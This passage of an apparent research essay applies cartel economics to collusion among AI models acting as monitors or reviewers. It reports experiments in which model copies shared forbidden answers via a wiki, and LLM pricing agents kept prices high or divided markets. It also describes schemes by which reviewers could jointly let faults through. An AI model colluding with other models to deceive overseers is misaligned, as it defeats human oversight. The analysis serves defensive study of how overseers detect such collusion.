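| Common price | What rivals actually charge each buyer | When a buyer talks, or after enough customers have left | Only if the buyer names the seller or most lost customers went to one rival |
| Output quotas | Every member's sales | When the next figures arrive | Yes, if the figures are honest |
| Market shares | Every member's sales and the total | When the next figures arrive | Yes, if the figures are honest |
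| Assigned customers | Whether its own customers still buy from it | At the customer's next order | Usually, since the customer now has another supplier |
| Territories | Who sells in its own territory | At or soon after the first sale there | Yes, if the goods can be traced to a seller |

Suppose three firms agree to sell 100 units each, and one sells only 90. Demand may have fallen, or either partner may have cheated. If the firm learns that total sales are still 300, it can rule out weak demand, but it still doesn't know which partner cheated. Individual figures of 90, 110 and 100 would identify the cheater if everyone reported honestly, but the firm that sold 110 has an incentive to report 100. If each firm instead has its own territory, a single delivery by a partner in another firm's territory identifies the cheater, and the injured firm can see it without a report from anyone.

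With only two participants, a firm that knows it did not cheat can blame the other, though it still has to rule out weak demand or some other innocent cause. In groups of three or more, a participant may know that somebody has defected but not who, and so be unable to respond without also hurting those who kept to the scheme. Harrington found that cartels which threatened aggressive pricing usually aimed the threat at the defector's own markets and customers, which required knowing who the defector was.

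In the stability condition, market division raises $q$ and lowers $f$, the chance of a false alarm. These changes reinforce each other because false alarms do the most damage where monitoring is poor.

Stigler ranked fixed market shares slightly above assigned customers. If the cartel can inspect output and make members that oversell compensate those that undersell, cutting prices is no longer profitable. Inspection is difficult for services, though, because there are no goods to count. Assigning every buyer to one seller also removes the short-run reason to cut prices, but the arrangement may come to seem unfair if one seller's customers triple their orders while another's halve theirs. If buyers come and go quickly, as they do in construction, there is no stable list of customers to divide.

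Territories partly solve this last problem, because a new customer belongs to whichever seller holds the area, but they don't solve the problem of unequal growth. A firm whose territory shrinks may keep to the agreement for a while and then demand a new one. The cartel then has to negotiate, even though every member can see everything it needs.

### Prices and quotas in practice

The makers of lysine, an amino acid for animal feed, agreed only on a price in November 1992 because some wanted to divide the market by territory and others by sales quotas. According to Harrington, the price rose to \$0.98 a pound but had fallen back to \$0.68 by March 1993. The firms agreed on quotas late that year, and from then on the cartel was highly effective. This one case doesn't prove that the quotas made the difference, since the firms also had another year to learn to work together. But it fits the view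 of a copper tube executive whom Harrington quotes, who thought that if firms allocated volumes, "prices would follow."

Policing the quotas took a lot of work. Every month, an employee of Ajinomoto, the largest producer, collected sales figures from all five firms and compiled them into a scorecard for their quarterly meetings. Some of the figures were false. According to a memo from January 1994, Ajinomoto itself had hidden 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors, and the Korean producer Cheil later said that it had consistently understated its sales. The members still treated the figures as useful, and at a meeting in January 1995 they were pleased to find only a small gap between the quotas and reported sales. Such a scheme can apparently survive some lying, provided there are limits to how much a member can hide.

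Outside records sometimes supplied those limits. The Japanese makers of sorbates, a group of food preservatives, reported less to their cartel than Japan's official export statistics showed. Their German partner, Hoechst, could see the difference because it had access to those statistics. The Japanese firms couldn't check Hoechst the same way, because they couldn't get the equivalent German figures. Under the stability condition, the scheme would have been more likely to fail on Hoechst's side, because Hoechst was harder to catch than its partners.

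Cartels also needed a way to handle honest reports of overselling. The citric acid cartel required any member that exceeded its sales quota to buy an amount equal to the excess from members that had sold less than theirs. By the end of 1991, Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) under this rule and was reluctant to do so. The cartel's chairman, a Hoffmann-La Roche executive, warned that refusing would destroy the trust the cartel depended on, and Haarmann & Reimer eventually complied.

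Harrington and Montero (2014) point out that quota cartels need not monitor and enforce at the same time. The makers of vitamins A and E spoke by telephone every week and exchanged national sales figures every month, but settled accounts only at year's end. A member ahead of its quota in June could slow its sales and avoid having to compensate anyone. Frequent monitoring let the cartel correct small deviations before they turned into disputes. It also required regular messages, which models without a communication channel could not exchange, though an overseer's shared dashboard might give them much of the same information.

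American sugar refiners instead made price cuts easier to see. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, 2001) studies the notes of the refiners' weekly meetings at the Sugar Institute, a trade association. The Institute standardised the terms on which refiners did business so that a discount would stand out, but it did not fix prices or output. Levenstein and Suslow describe how refiners kept finding ways to cheat that the rules did not cover, and how the group kept adding rules. The refiners could watch each other's prices only because they had removed most of the other ways to compete, which took continual discussion.

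The Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s, agreed on market shares. According to Porter's 1983 study, its office compiled weekly accounts that showed each railway the total shipped. A railway could therefore tell whether its share had fallen, but it could not tell from the total alone whether the cause was cheating or bad luck, or who had cheated. Collusion broke down repeatedly. Levenstein and Suslow count three episodes of collusion among railways of the American Midwest from 1879 on, lasting 1.7 years on average, and mention that grain brokers stored their goods in Chicago while waiting for the next breakdown. In Green and Porter's theory, the price wars that follow such breakdowns are part of how a cartel works, so the three episodes could also count as one long scheme with interruptions.

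### Dividing customers and territories

Nearly all of the roughly 20 European cartels that Harrington examined had a scheme for dividing sales, and their internal documents suggest that many cared more about the division than about the price. Most used sales quotas. Several followed what Harrington calls the home-market principle, under which members stay out of each other's domestic markets or at least sell less there. Some assigned customers to particular members. The makers of choline chloride, an animal feed additive, used all three methods.

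The choline chloride cartel had three European and three North American members. In November 1992 they agreed that the Europeans would leave North America by the middle of 1993, and that two of the North American firms would leave western Europe by the same date and eastern Europe a year later. The European Commission found in 1990 that Solvay and ICI had divided the market for soda ash, an industrial chemical, with Solvay supplying continental western Europe and ICI the United Kingdom. Delivery Hero and Glovo also agreed to divide countries between them, in a market for online services.

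A firm can police such a scheme with information it already has. Harrington notes that a seller will surely know when a customer assigned to it buys from someone else. In the industrial gas trade, suppliers usually own the cylinders and mark them, so a salesman who visits a customer can see whose gas it uses. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) describes how Hoffmann-La Roche used Japan's public export statistics to monitor Takeda in the vitamin B2 cartel. The national total was enough because Roche knew that Takeda was the only cartel member producing in Japan.

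Dividing a market can even replace payments between cartel members. Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey describes Martin Pesendorfer's comparison of two groups of dairies that rigged bids for school milk contracts between 1980 and 1991. In Florida, the dairies let their market shares vary and used side payments to compensate the losers. In Texas, they apparently divided the market and made no side payments. Both groups colluded for a long time and came close to the monopoly outcome. Pesendorfer argues that a large cartel with many contracts to distribute can share the gains well enough without payments. Models that cannot transfer anything to one another would be in the same position as the Texas dairies if their overseer gave them enough separate tasks to divide.

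In their 2010 study, Levenstein and Suslow found that 80% of 81 international cartels had divided territories or customers. In the older samples of American prosecutions that they survey, the share is only 26 to 35%, even though those samples also count production quotas as a form of market allocation. Part of the gap must exist because international cartels can split the market along national borders, while firms from a single country have to draw their own boundaries. National borders are an obvious choice, and differences in language, currency and distribution reinforce them.

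National borders also make it harder to infer that cartels chose territories because they were easy to police. Shipping goods abroad costs money, and firms know their home customers best, so even competing firms sell mostly at home. A cartel may have divided the market by country because each member could supply its own country at the lowest cost, and easier monitoring may have been a side benefit. Harrington suggests distinguishing collusion from ordinary geography by checking what happens to imports when the price rises. In a competitive market imports should rise too, because the higher price attracts foreign sellers, whereas under a home-market agreement they fall.

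AI models have no transport costs, so this reason for choosing territories would not apply to them. But each model may still be better at some tasks than others, so a division of tasks that looks like a scheme could just be specialisation.

Cartel members also worried that outsiders would notice a division. In the lysine cartel, ADM argued against assigning customers because leaving each other's customers alone would arouse suspicion, and the cartel dropped the idea. The zinc phosphate producers took turns supplying their largest customer, the Finnish company Teknos. They realised that a regular rotation might look odd to Teknos, so they made it irregular and at one stage gave the same producer the contract three times in a row. The irregular rotation was also harder for them to follow without talking, and they discussed the next supplier at every meeting.

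Stigler thought that assigning buyers was an obvious and easily detected violation of American competition law, and inferred that the law would push cartels towards less efficient schemes. This may be another reason why the American samples contain so little market division. But in Levenstein and Suslow's sample of international cartels, those that had divided territories or customers were significantly less likely to be broken up by the authorities. One plausible reason is that they needed fewer meetings and fewer shared figures to check on each other, and so left less evidence. Cartels that relied on trade associations, which produce many written records, were more likely to be broken up.

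### How long cartels lasted and what ended them

If easy policing keeps a cartel together, cartels that divide territories should collapse less often than others. Levenstein and Suslow's sample of 81 cartels, all convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990, can be used to test this. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Just under 10% ended within two years, while a third of those that lasted more than five years also lasted more than ten.

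| Sample | Number of cartels | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| International cartels, 1920–1939, excluding those that the Second World War ended | 28 | 3.7 years |
| American prosecutions, 1955–1997 | 1,348 | 5.4 years |
| Legal Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 years |
| International cartels convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 years |

The averages come from two studies by Levenstein and Suslow and depend partly on how a cartel's end is defined. The 3.7-year figure measures the time until a key member left or the members had to restructure the cartel, while other studies measure the time until formal dissolution. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* gives five to eight years as the usual rule of thumb and warns that some of the data behind that range are old.

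Competition authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels, sometimes after a member had applied for leniency. About a sixth had already broken up because members cheated or outside producers took too much of the market. Levenstein and Suslow name cheating as the main cause in only six cases, and even those cartels lasted 7.7 years on average. In many other cartels, members cheated a little for years without ending the arrangement. Outside producers could be more dangerous. The vitamin B6 cartel gave up after Chinese producers raised their market share from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993.

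Levenstein and Suslow separately estimated the risk that an authority would break up a cartel without a member's help and the risk of "natural death", which included both internal collapse and a member's decision to go to the authorities. Market division reduced the first risk but had no significant effect on the second. This counts against the idea that territories hold a cartel together by making defection visible.

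This result is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that dividing territories helps cartels last. Four fifths of the cartels had divided the market, which leaves only about 16 for comparison, and those may have been unusual. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that a cartel without such a common practice probably differed in what its members could already see. Firms may have adopted territories because they struggled to watch each other, and those that could do so easily may not have needed them. The two groups could then last equally long even if territories helped.

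Zhou found a similar problem in 135 European cartels when studying a different practice, in which members exchange private information and compensate each other based on it. In a simple comparison, cartels that did this lasted no longer than the rest. But when Zhou used language differences between the firms to correct for which cartels had chosen the practice, the results were consistent with it making cartels last longer. Nobody seems to have made the same correction for territories.

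Compensation and punishment had clearer effects in Levenstein and Suslow's sample. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how members would make up for overselling, and these were less likely to die naturally. Only 19% carried out punishments, and those cartels were more likely to die naturally. This suggests that a cartel which has to punish members is already in trouble, often because they disagree about the terms. It doesn't show that threats are useless, since almost every cartel had some threat in reserve. When the district heating pipe producer Løgstør refused terms proposed by the market leader, ABB, prices in major markets fell by 20%, though the cartel survived.

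Patience also mattered, mainly that of the weakest member. Cartels broke up more often when one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, but market interest rates had no significant effect. *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a later study by the same economists, did find more breakups when real interest rates were high. It covered more than 500 American cartels that the government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The finding about the weakest member fits the point that a scheme fails as soon as the stability condition fails for one participant.

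Like Harrington's sample, these samples are biased towards cartels that failed or that an authority caught, a problem Stigler noticed in 1964. Levenstein and Suslow add that very short cartels may never attract attention, which would make the average durations too high, while cartels that are still running would make them too low. The direction of the overall error is unknown, so the figures are a poor guide to how long an undetected scheme would last.

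Members of all 81 cartels also met face to face, so the records don't show that firms could have agreed on territories without communicating. They do show what firms needed to observe once they had agreed on a scheme, and this probably applies to models too.

### When a cartel does better knowing less

Two of Harrington's cartels deliberately limited the information their members shared, although more information has always helped the cartel so far. At meetings on the Italian market, makers of isostatic graphite passed around a calculator, and each firm added its own sales to the running total. Each firm could then work out its own share of the total, but not the others' shares. Four plasterboard producers got the same result by sending their figures to an independent consultant, who returned only the sum. Harrington could not explain why the cartels wanted this privacy, or how well they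 could enforce an agreement without knowing each member's share.

Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky offer an explanation in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018). They study firms that each act as a monopolist at home and stay out of the others' markets, and show that such a cartel can sometimes sustain higher profits when members know less about one another. Information helps members detect a defection, but it also helps a would-be defector choose the best moment. A local monopolist can see an invasion of its own market without its partners' figures, so sharing them adds little to detection while still helping the defector.

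In a small example, two firms each have a home market that yields a profit of 10 in a good period and 2 in a bad one. Good and bad periods are equally likely, and the two markets vary independently. The price is the same in good and bad periods, and only the number of customers changes. A firm that invades its partner's market by charging slightly less takes that market's whole profit for one period, after which both firms compete and earn nothing. The invader therefore gives up an average of 6 in every later period, which is worth $6\delta/(1-\delta)$.

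If the firm can't tell whether its partner is having a good period, it expects to gain 6 from an invasion. It stays out if

$$6 \le \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, } \delta \ge 0.5$$

If it can tell, it will wait for a good period and gain 10. The scheme then holds only if

$$10 \le \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, } \delta \ge 0.625$$

With a discount factor of 0.55, the scheme holds when the firms are ignorant of each other's markets but fails when they are informed. Informed firms could sustain it by charging less in good periods, which makes invading each other's markets less tempting, but they would give up some of the profit from collusion.

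The argument depends on each firm being able to see for itself when another enters its territory. Under a common price or a quota, a member relies on figures from the others to detect cheating, so privacy would usually weaken the scheme. The earlier advice to let models see less of each other's conduct therefore applies less generally than it seemed. Hiding who reported a fault hurts a scheme by making defection harder to notice, but hiding how much a model would gain by reporting one can help a scheme survive, because the model then has more trouble picking the best time to defect. If two models have divided work between them and each can see when the other touches its part, an overseer who withholds information about the rewards in the other part may be protecting the division.

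## Which schemes can be reached without messages

Models that cannot communicate may never start a scheme if they expect different things of one another, even if the scheme would be stable and easy for them to enforce. Their chances depend largely on whether the scheme needs them all to make the same choice or each to make a different one.

### Focal points and precedent

Suppose two people who cannot talk win a prize if they both say heads or both say tails. The payoffs favour neither side of the coin, so players who ignored the names could expect to match only half the time. Most people say heads, so they usually win. Thomas Schelling described this game in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the book that introduced focal points. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the Eiffel Tower as another example, for two people who must find each other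 in Paris.

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1994) distinguished several ways in which people arrive at the same option. With primary salience, an option comes to mind first, even for someone with no reason to match anybody. With secondary salience, a player guesses what will come to mind first for the other player. With Schelling salience, a player looks for an option that some rule makes unique, even if nobody would have thought of it first. Language models also seem to choose differently when they have a reason to match. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models for any positive number, 5.8% of the answers were 1. The share rose to 78.8% when the prompt promised a reward for matching another model.

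Sellers may also use focal points. *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations* (Lewis, 2015) found that American petrol stations charge more and change prices less often where more prices end in odd digits, especially 5 or 9. The pattern fits tacit collusion around those prices, though it is only a correlation.

Precedent, meaning what others visibly did before, can make a previously unremarkable option stand out. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller (1990) analysed players who repeat a coordination game without shared names for the options. At first the players can only choose at random. Once they happen to coordinate, they can repeat the choices that worked, so one lucky round is enough to establish a convention if they can see what happened and remember it. Models that keep no memory between runs would have to coordinate by luck each time, unless they can read a log of earlier runs.

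### Matching and dividing

Letting every fault through is a matching scheme, because all the reviewers do the same thing. But the overseer instructs every reviewer to check honestly, which makes honest checking a competing focal point. A dividing scheme requires the reviewers to make different choices, for example when each keeps to its own part of the code or they take turns.

Copies of one model match easily, and for the same reason they find it hard to divide. If a model always answers a given prompt in the same way, two copies with that prompt will always match and never divide. To divide, they have to choose at random. Suppose there are two areas, nothing distinguishes the two copies, and each picks the first area with probability $p$. They end up in different areas with chance

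$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and reach one half only if $p$ is exactly one half. For $n$ copies and $n$ areas the best possible chance is $n!/n^n$. With four copies and four areas that is $4!/4^4 = 24/256$, or about 9% a round.

Copies that fail to choose different areas can try again. Two copies need two rounds on average, and four copies that start afresh after every failure need nearly eleven. That falls to about three if any copy that finds itself alone in an area stays there and the rest choose again among the remaining areas. But each copy then has to see which areas had exactly one occupant and carry that information into the next round. An overseer's shared log could show them this and preserve it between rounds.

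Names, seats or task order can let copies make different choices without relying on luck. If an overseer calls two instances Reviewer 1 and Reviewer 2 and gives them a numbered list of files, each can follow the rule "start with the file that has my number". The copies then only have to pick the same rule, which turns the division problem into a matching problem.

Ballestero and colleagues measured how well models and people coordinate when nothing distinguishes the players. They asked 301 people and 16 language models twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some were told to give any valid answer, some to match an unseen partner's answer, and some to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

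| | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies of the same model were much better than people at giving matching answers and much worse at giving different ones. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time even when the prompt rewarded different answers, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so only 11% of the time. Many models reasoned correctly that they should name something obscure, but copies that reason alike can settle on the same obscure answer. Copies differed more often when Ballestero and colleagues told them to write out a long list and pick from it at random. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped copies differ but made them worse at matching.

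These figures overstate how well copies would divide a fixed set of tasks, because two players who can name any city in the world have many ways to avoid each other. If they had only two areas to choose from, their chance of choosing different ones would be at most one half. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at randomising.

### What people manage without talking

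In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), students played firms selling an identical product, with and without a chat window. In each round, every firm chose a price from 0 to 100, production cost nothing, and the firm with the lowest price took the whole market. The game lasted at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 5 in 6 chance of being followed by another. The table gives the average selling prices and the discount factor required to sustain a common price, $1 - 1/N$.

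| Firms | Discount factor required | Price without chat | Price with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

If the chance of another round, 0.83, serves as the discount factor, four firms could have sustained a price of 100. Without chat, their prices stayed far below that, although every firm could see every price. The scheme was stable, but the firms had no way to start it. Only pairs of firms kept the price well above cost without talking, but they almost never reached 99 or 100. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, also found that two firms collude tacitly more easily than four or six, in a game where firms choose quantities instead of prices.

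With chat, all the firms charged 100 in the first round in 14 of the 24 markets. In five markets, players used chat to arrange to take turns, with one firm charging 99 and winning all the customers while the others charged 100. Nobody broke such an arrangement. Chat also helped after a defection. Fonseca and Normann counted 19 cases in which a firm undercut a common price of 100 by charging 99. In eight of them, the players talked it over and kept the price from falling further in the next round. Models that cannot exchange messages would have no comparable way to apologise or offer compensation.

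Groups of four that talked in the first half of the experiment still sold at 67 on average in the second half, when they could no longer talk, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. This result comes from only six markets, and their prices varied widely, but it suggests that an overseer who closes a channel should also remove the participants' memory of what they agreed through it.

The content of the messages matters too. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) compared hard information, which is verifiable and concerns past conduct, with soft information, which is unverifiable and concerns future plans. Soft information raised prices substantially and hard information only slightly. In laboratory experiments by Andres and co-authors, talk raised prices only when participants were very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave. Both findings are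 mildly reassuring for an overseer who has to share records among models, because records show what the other models did, not what they intend to do.

Communication may still be useful after firms have settled on a scheme. *On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) analyses Stigler's problem of secret price cuts in a market where no firm sees its rivals' prices or sales. For a given discount factor, it identifies conditions under which costless, unverified messages allow near-perfect collusion, while every equilibrium without messages falls short of it by a definite margin. The messages help because they improve monitoring, so they would be less useful to models that can read full logs of one another's work.

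*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studies 15 years of prices from every petrol station in Perth, Australia. A state programme required each station to submit its next day's price by 2 p.m. and then keep that price for 24 hours. The government published all the prices, so the chains could monitor one another perfectly, but they had to choose their prices simultaneously.

Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles, with a large jump followed by small daily cuts. In April 2009 BP, the largest chain, began to raise its prices every Wednesday, and its rivals followed on Thursday. In August Caltex moved its increases to Friday and the others followed, but BP kept to Wednesday for four more months, even though this left its prices 10 to 15% above its rivals' for two days each week. A price war followed. In one week in March 2010, BP skipped Wednesday and raised its prices on Thursday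 instead. The next week BP went back to Wednesday, and the three other large chains raised their prices on Thursday.

BP then seems to have tested whether the others still needed it to lead. About ten weeks later it skipped its Wednesday price rise again, and two of the three chains failed to raise their prices on Thursday. In later tests they did raise them, and in August 2012 BP stopped leading. The chains had also converged on daily cuts of exactly two cents a litre. The average margin rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Part of that rise was a national trend, and Byrne and de Roos put the part specific to Perth at 1.00 to 3.49 cents, depending on the sample.

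Price data can't rule out private conversations, but the slow and costly trial and error suggests that BP was using its prices as messages. The process took more than three years, or roughly 1,200 daily price decisions, and relied on complete public records, the same few participants throughout, and a leader willing to lose sales. Models could get through 1,200 rounds quickly, so the lack of a lasting record may protect an overseer more than the number of rounds required.

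Disagreement over how to divide the gains can also delay coordination. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes how large petrol retailers in Melbourne made offers and counteroffers through their prices for three years, with several kinds of price war, before they found a stable arrangement. The retailers, which shared prices through a private platform, raised margins by about 30% over seven years, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. Copies of one model with the same goal might have nothing to bargain over.

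### What stands out to language models

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It put each question to the models 90 times, shuffling the order of the options. Models agreed with one another more often than people did when asked only to pick an option. When asked to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

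People often matched by choosing something with cultural meaning, while the models relied more on structure, such as which option was in the middle. More reasoning did not help the models. Aharon and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, which did not help it match because the order had changed. A prompt that asked for the most culturally relevant option raised the models' matching rate to the human level or above. Groups of models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups.

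In a second task, the Bargaining Table game, two players sit at different places on a nine-by-nine board and assign each disk either to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on a disk, its new owner gets its value; if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Any complete division is a Nash equilibrium, so a game with ten disks has 1,024 equilibria. Playing against recorded human choices, gpt-oss-120B did about as well as a fixed strategy of giving each disk to the nearest player. The larger of two gpt-oss models did better than the smaller in this game, but more reasoning again made no difference. The players' positions distinguished them, as reviewer numbers or file order might in an oversight setting.

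### Copies that meet on a wiki

Both of these studies of models looked at how well pairs matched, and neither involved breaking a rule. Tan and colleagues tested whether larger groups of copies would find one another when their instructions forbade them to cooperate. They gave 2 to 128 copies of a model the same four-question quiz. Each question asked for the share of workers in construction jobs in an American state, but the correct answers were random numbers, so no model could know them from training. Each copy's private notes gave two of the four answers. In every round, half the copies had the answer and the other half needed it.

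The copies could all read and write to a wiki with no search function or list of pages, so a copy had to type a page's exact title to see it. The prompt forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's and did not mention that the other participants were copies. A copy without the answer could therefore get it only by guessing a title that another copy had used. Tan and colleagues define the collusion rate as the share of these opportunities in which the copy read the correct answer on the wiki and then gave it.

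Across five models, the average success rate rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128, mainly because more copies give a searching copy more chances to find the answer. If each copy that holds the answer has a 20% chance of posting it under the title that a searching copy opens, the chance that at least one will do so is 20% in a pair, where one copy holds the answer, and 83% in a swarm of 16, where eight do. The measured rates rose more slowly, partly because a copy that opens an unusual title may find nothing however large the swarm is.

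The experiment tests only part of a scheme. The copies had to choose a title without communicating, but once two of them had chosen the same one, the wiki carried the answer from one to the other. Models with no shared place to write could still choose the same title, but they could not use it to pass on an answer. The clearest measure of coordination without messages is therefore how often two copies independently chose the same title in the first round, which was 30% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 64% for Gemma 3 27B. A copy also gave up nothing by posting an answer, so the results show that copies can reach a scheme, but not that the scheme would survive a reward for defecting.

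### How precedent adds to collusion

Tan and colleagues could predict the collusion rate in swarms of up to 16 copies from the behaviour of pairs, usually to within about two percentage points. In larger swarms, most models colluded more than predicted. Pages in these swarms held notes from many copies, and the notes acted as precedent.

The effect was clearest in Gemma. In 64-copy swarms, some copies read a wiki page in the first round but did not hold an answer until the second. They posted that answer 38% of the time if the page had 16 to 31 notes, and 68% of the time if it had 32 to 63. To test whether the page caused this, Tan and colleagues showed pairs of copies pages from real 64-copy games. The pairs' posting rate rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large swarms.

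Gemma's copies seem to have posted because they took the notes as showing what participants normally do, rather than in return for an answer they had needed. Posting rose from 19% to 42% when the notes contained that answer, but to 65% when the same notes were about another state. If that is right, collusion can spread by imitation, without any threat of punishment, and an overseer can't stop it by making partners' defections harder to see. Removing the first visible violations might be more effective.

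Precedent affected other models differently. In pairs of Qwen3-8B, 23 of the 72 copies that found only their own note on the page they read in the first round later stopped using the wiki. None of the 28 that found another copy's note stopped. In large swarms, nearly every page had notes from others, so few copies stopped using the wiki. But copies of Qwen3-14B became less likely to post as the swarm grew.

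Collusion also depended somewhat on what copies were told about one another. Four Gemma copies had a collusion rate 18 points higher when the prompt said the others had the same weights and instructions than when it called them instances of the same agent. This would be expected if the copies reasoned superrationally, but the difference had mostly disappeared in groups of 16. Ballestero and colleagues found that telling a model it faced an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on its choices.

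### Why capability did not predict collusion

Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in swarms of 16, with and without the rule against sharing. Removing the rule raised the collusion rate in eight models, lowered it in two and made no clear difference in four. With the rule in place, Gemma 3 27B still colluded in 73% of opportunities and Qwen3-8B in 62%. Gemma's collusion rate was 11 percentage points lower without the rule. They suggest that the prohibition itself may have given the copies the idea, but did not test this.

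With the rule, models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and short reasoning, colluded less. That trend depended on four Claude models from Anthropic, which hardly colluded at all under the rule. Without the rule, there was no clear trend.

The collusion rate depends on which titles a model's copies tend to choose and how often they post, and neither necessarily changes with capability. Qwen3-32B copies that held an answer posted it in only 3 to 7% of rounds, compared with 86 to 96% for the smaller 4B and 8B versions. With 128 copies, Qwen3-32B colluded in 13% of opportunities and Gemma in 93%.

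Models that rarely collude may still be able to coordinate. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule, but without it they settled on one title and colluded in 55% of opportunities. An overseer who cannot assume that a model will follow instructions learns more about Opus 4.6 from the result without the rule. The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki and essentially never colluded, with or without the rule. Because they hardly tried, even the result without the rule is weak evidence about whether they could coordinate if they wanted to.

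### Mixed swarms

Different models find different titles obvious. Qwen3-8B usually repeated the wording of the question, while Gemma preferred a title that Qwen3-8B chose only 3% of the time. A Qwen copy and a Gemma copy picked the same title in only 5.4% of cases. In an even mix of the two models, two copies drawn at random therefore match with chance

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.054) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0.64) \approx 0.26$$

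whereas the average for the two models on their own is 0.47.

Collusion fell by less than this. A swarm with eight copies of each of two models took 60% of its chances to collude, compared with an average of 66% for the two unmixed swarms of 16. The gap grew to 15 points with only two copies of each. Copies mostly found answers on pages their own model had written, so each model behaved like a smaller swarm. Mixes of three models fell further below the unmixed average, by 9 to 16 points.

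The comparison with an average can make mixing look more effective than it is. Replacing half of a Gemma swarm with Qwen3-8B lowered collusion from 73% to 60%, but replacing half of a Qwen3-8B swarm with Gemma barely changed it, from 58% to 60%. Models from different developers can also share focal points. A copy of Gemma and a copy of Qwen3-32B chose the same title 45% of the time, more often than two copies of Qwen3-32B did, although that estimate rests on fewer than 200 Qwen3-32B titles. Before relying on model diversity as a safeguard, an overseer would need to measure how often the particular models match.

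## Comparing the schemes open to AI models

Reviewers that always agree could be following any of at least four schemes, and a safeguard that breaks one may not affect another. Under common restraint, all participants hold back equally, for example by reporting only the worst faults when they act as monitors. Under a division, each stays out of the others' areas. Under a rotation, they take turns benefiting. Under mutual approval, each approves the other's work without checking it.

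The schemes can be compared by whether the models can settle on them without exchanging messages, whether partners can see a defection, whether they can punish it, and whether the overseer can see the scheme. A scheme without punishment can still last if no model gains by defecting, and in some schemes none does.

### Common restraint

Common restraint is a matching scheme, so copies of one model don't have to work out who does what, but they do have to settle how far to hold back. Reporting nothing is an obvious option. Partial restraint, such as reporting half the faults, probably takes trial and error because it is not an obvious choice.

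Language models have sustained restraint in small markets. In the pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues, patient sellers kept prices above the competitive level, while short-sighted pairs stayed close to it. Restraint also failed when a language model faced a simpler program that learned its prices by trial and error. Keppo and colleagues think the program could not interpret the pricing patterns the language model used to try to establish cooperation.

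Restraint doesn't need everyone to take part. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms of unequal size, each run by GPT-4, chose how much to produce. In all three runs, the four largest firms, which together held 95% of the market, produced less than the competitive amount, while the smallest produced more. Every firm still earned at least its competitive profit. Similarly, an overseer might change very little by adding one honest reviewer that sees only a twentieth of the work.

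Punishment is the weak point. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied running markets, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared its rival's response with the rival's behavior in the original. Of nine pricing agents that were prompted but not specially trained, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched the cut almost exactly, although only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices. Several of the others set high prices by a rule of thumb, regardless of the market. A seller that undercut them would have profited without retaliation, so nothing enforced the high prices, though customers would still pay them until a seller undercut.

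To detect shared restraint, an overseer has to know what unrestrained work looks like. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives two warning signs for markets: several firms changing their output in the same direction at once, and outputs staying unusually close together for several rounds. Innocent reviewers would show both patterns if they all received a batch of good code. A sample of work with known faults is more informative, because the overseer knows how many faults the reviewers should have reported.

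### Division

The best-known experiment on division is in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025). Copies of one model ran two firms that could each make products A and B. One firm could make A for \$40 a unit and B for \$50, and the other had the opposite costs. Each could make up to 100 units a round. The market lasted 50 rounds, though the firms didn't know that. They saw prices and their own market shares and profits for up to 15 past rounds, and could leave notes for themselves but not for each other.

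In one run from the revised version, two GPT-4.1 firms ended up with one product each and no overlap. Consumers gained 27% less from the market than they would have under competition. GPT-4.1 firms also divided the market when the two costs were almost equal, at \$49 and \$50.

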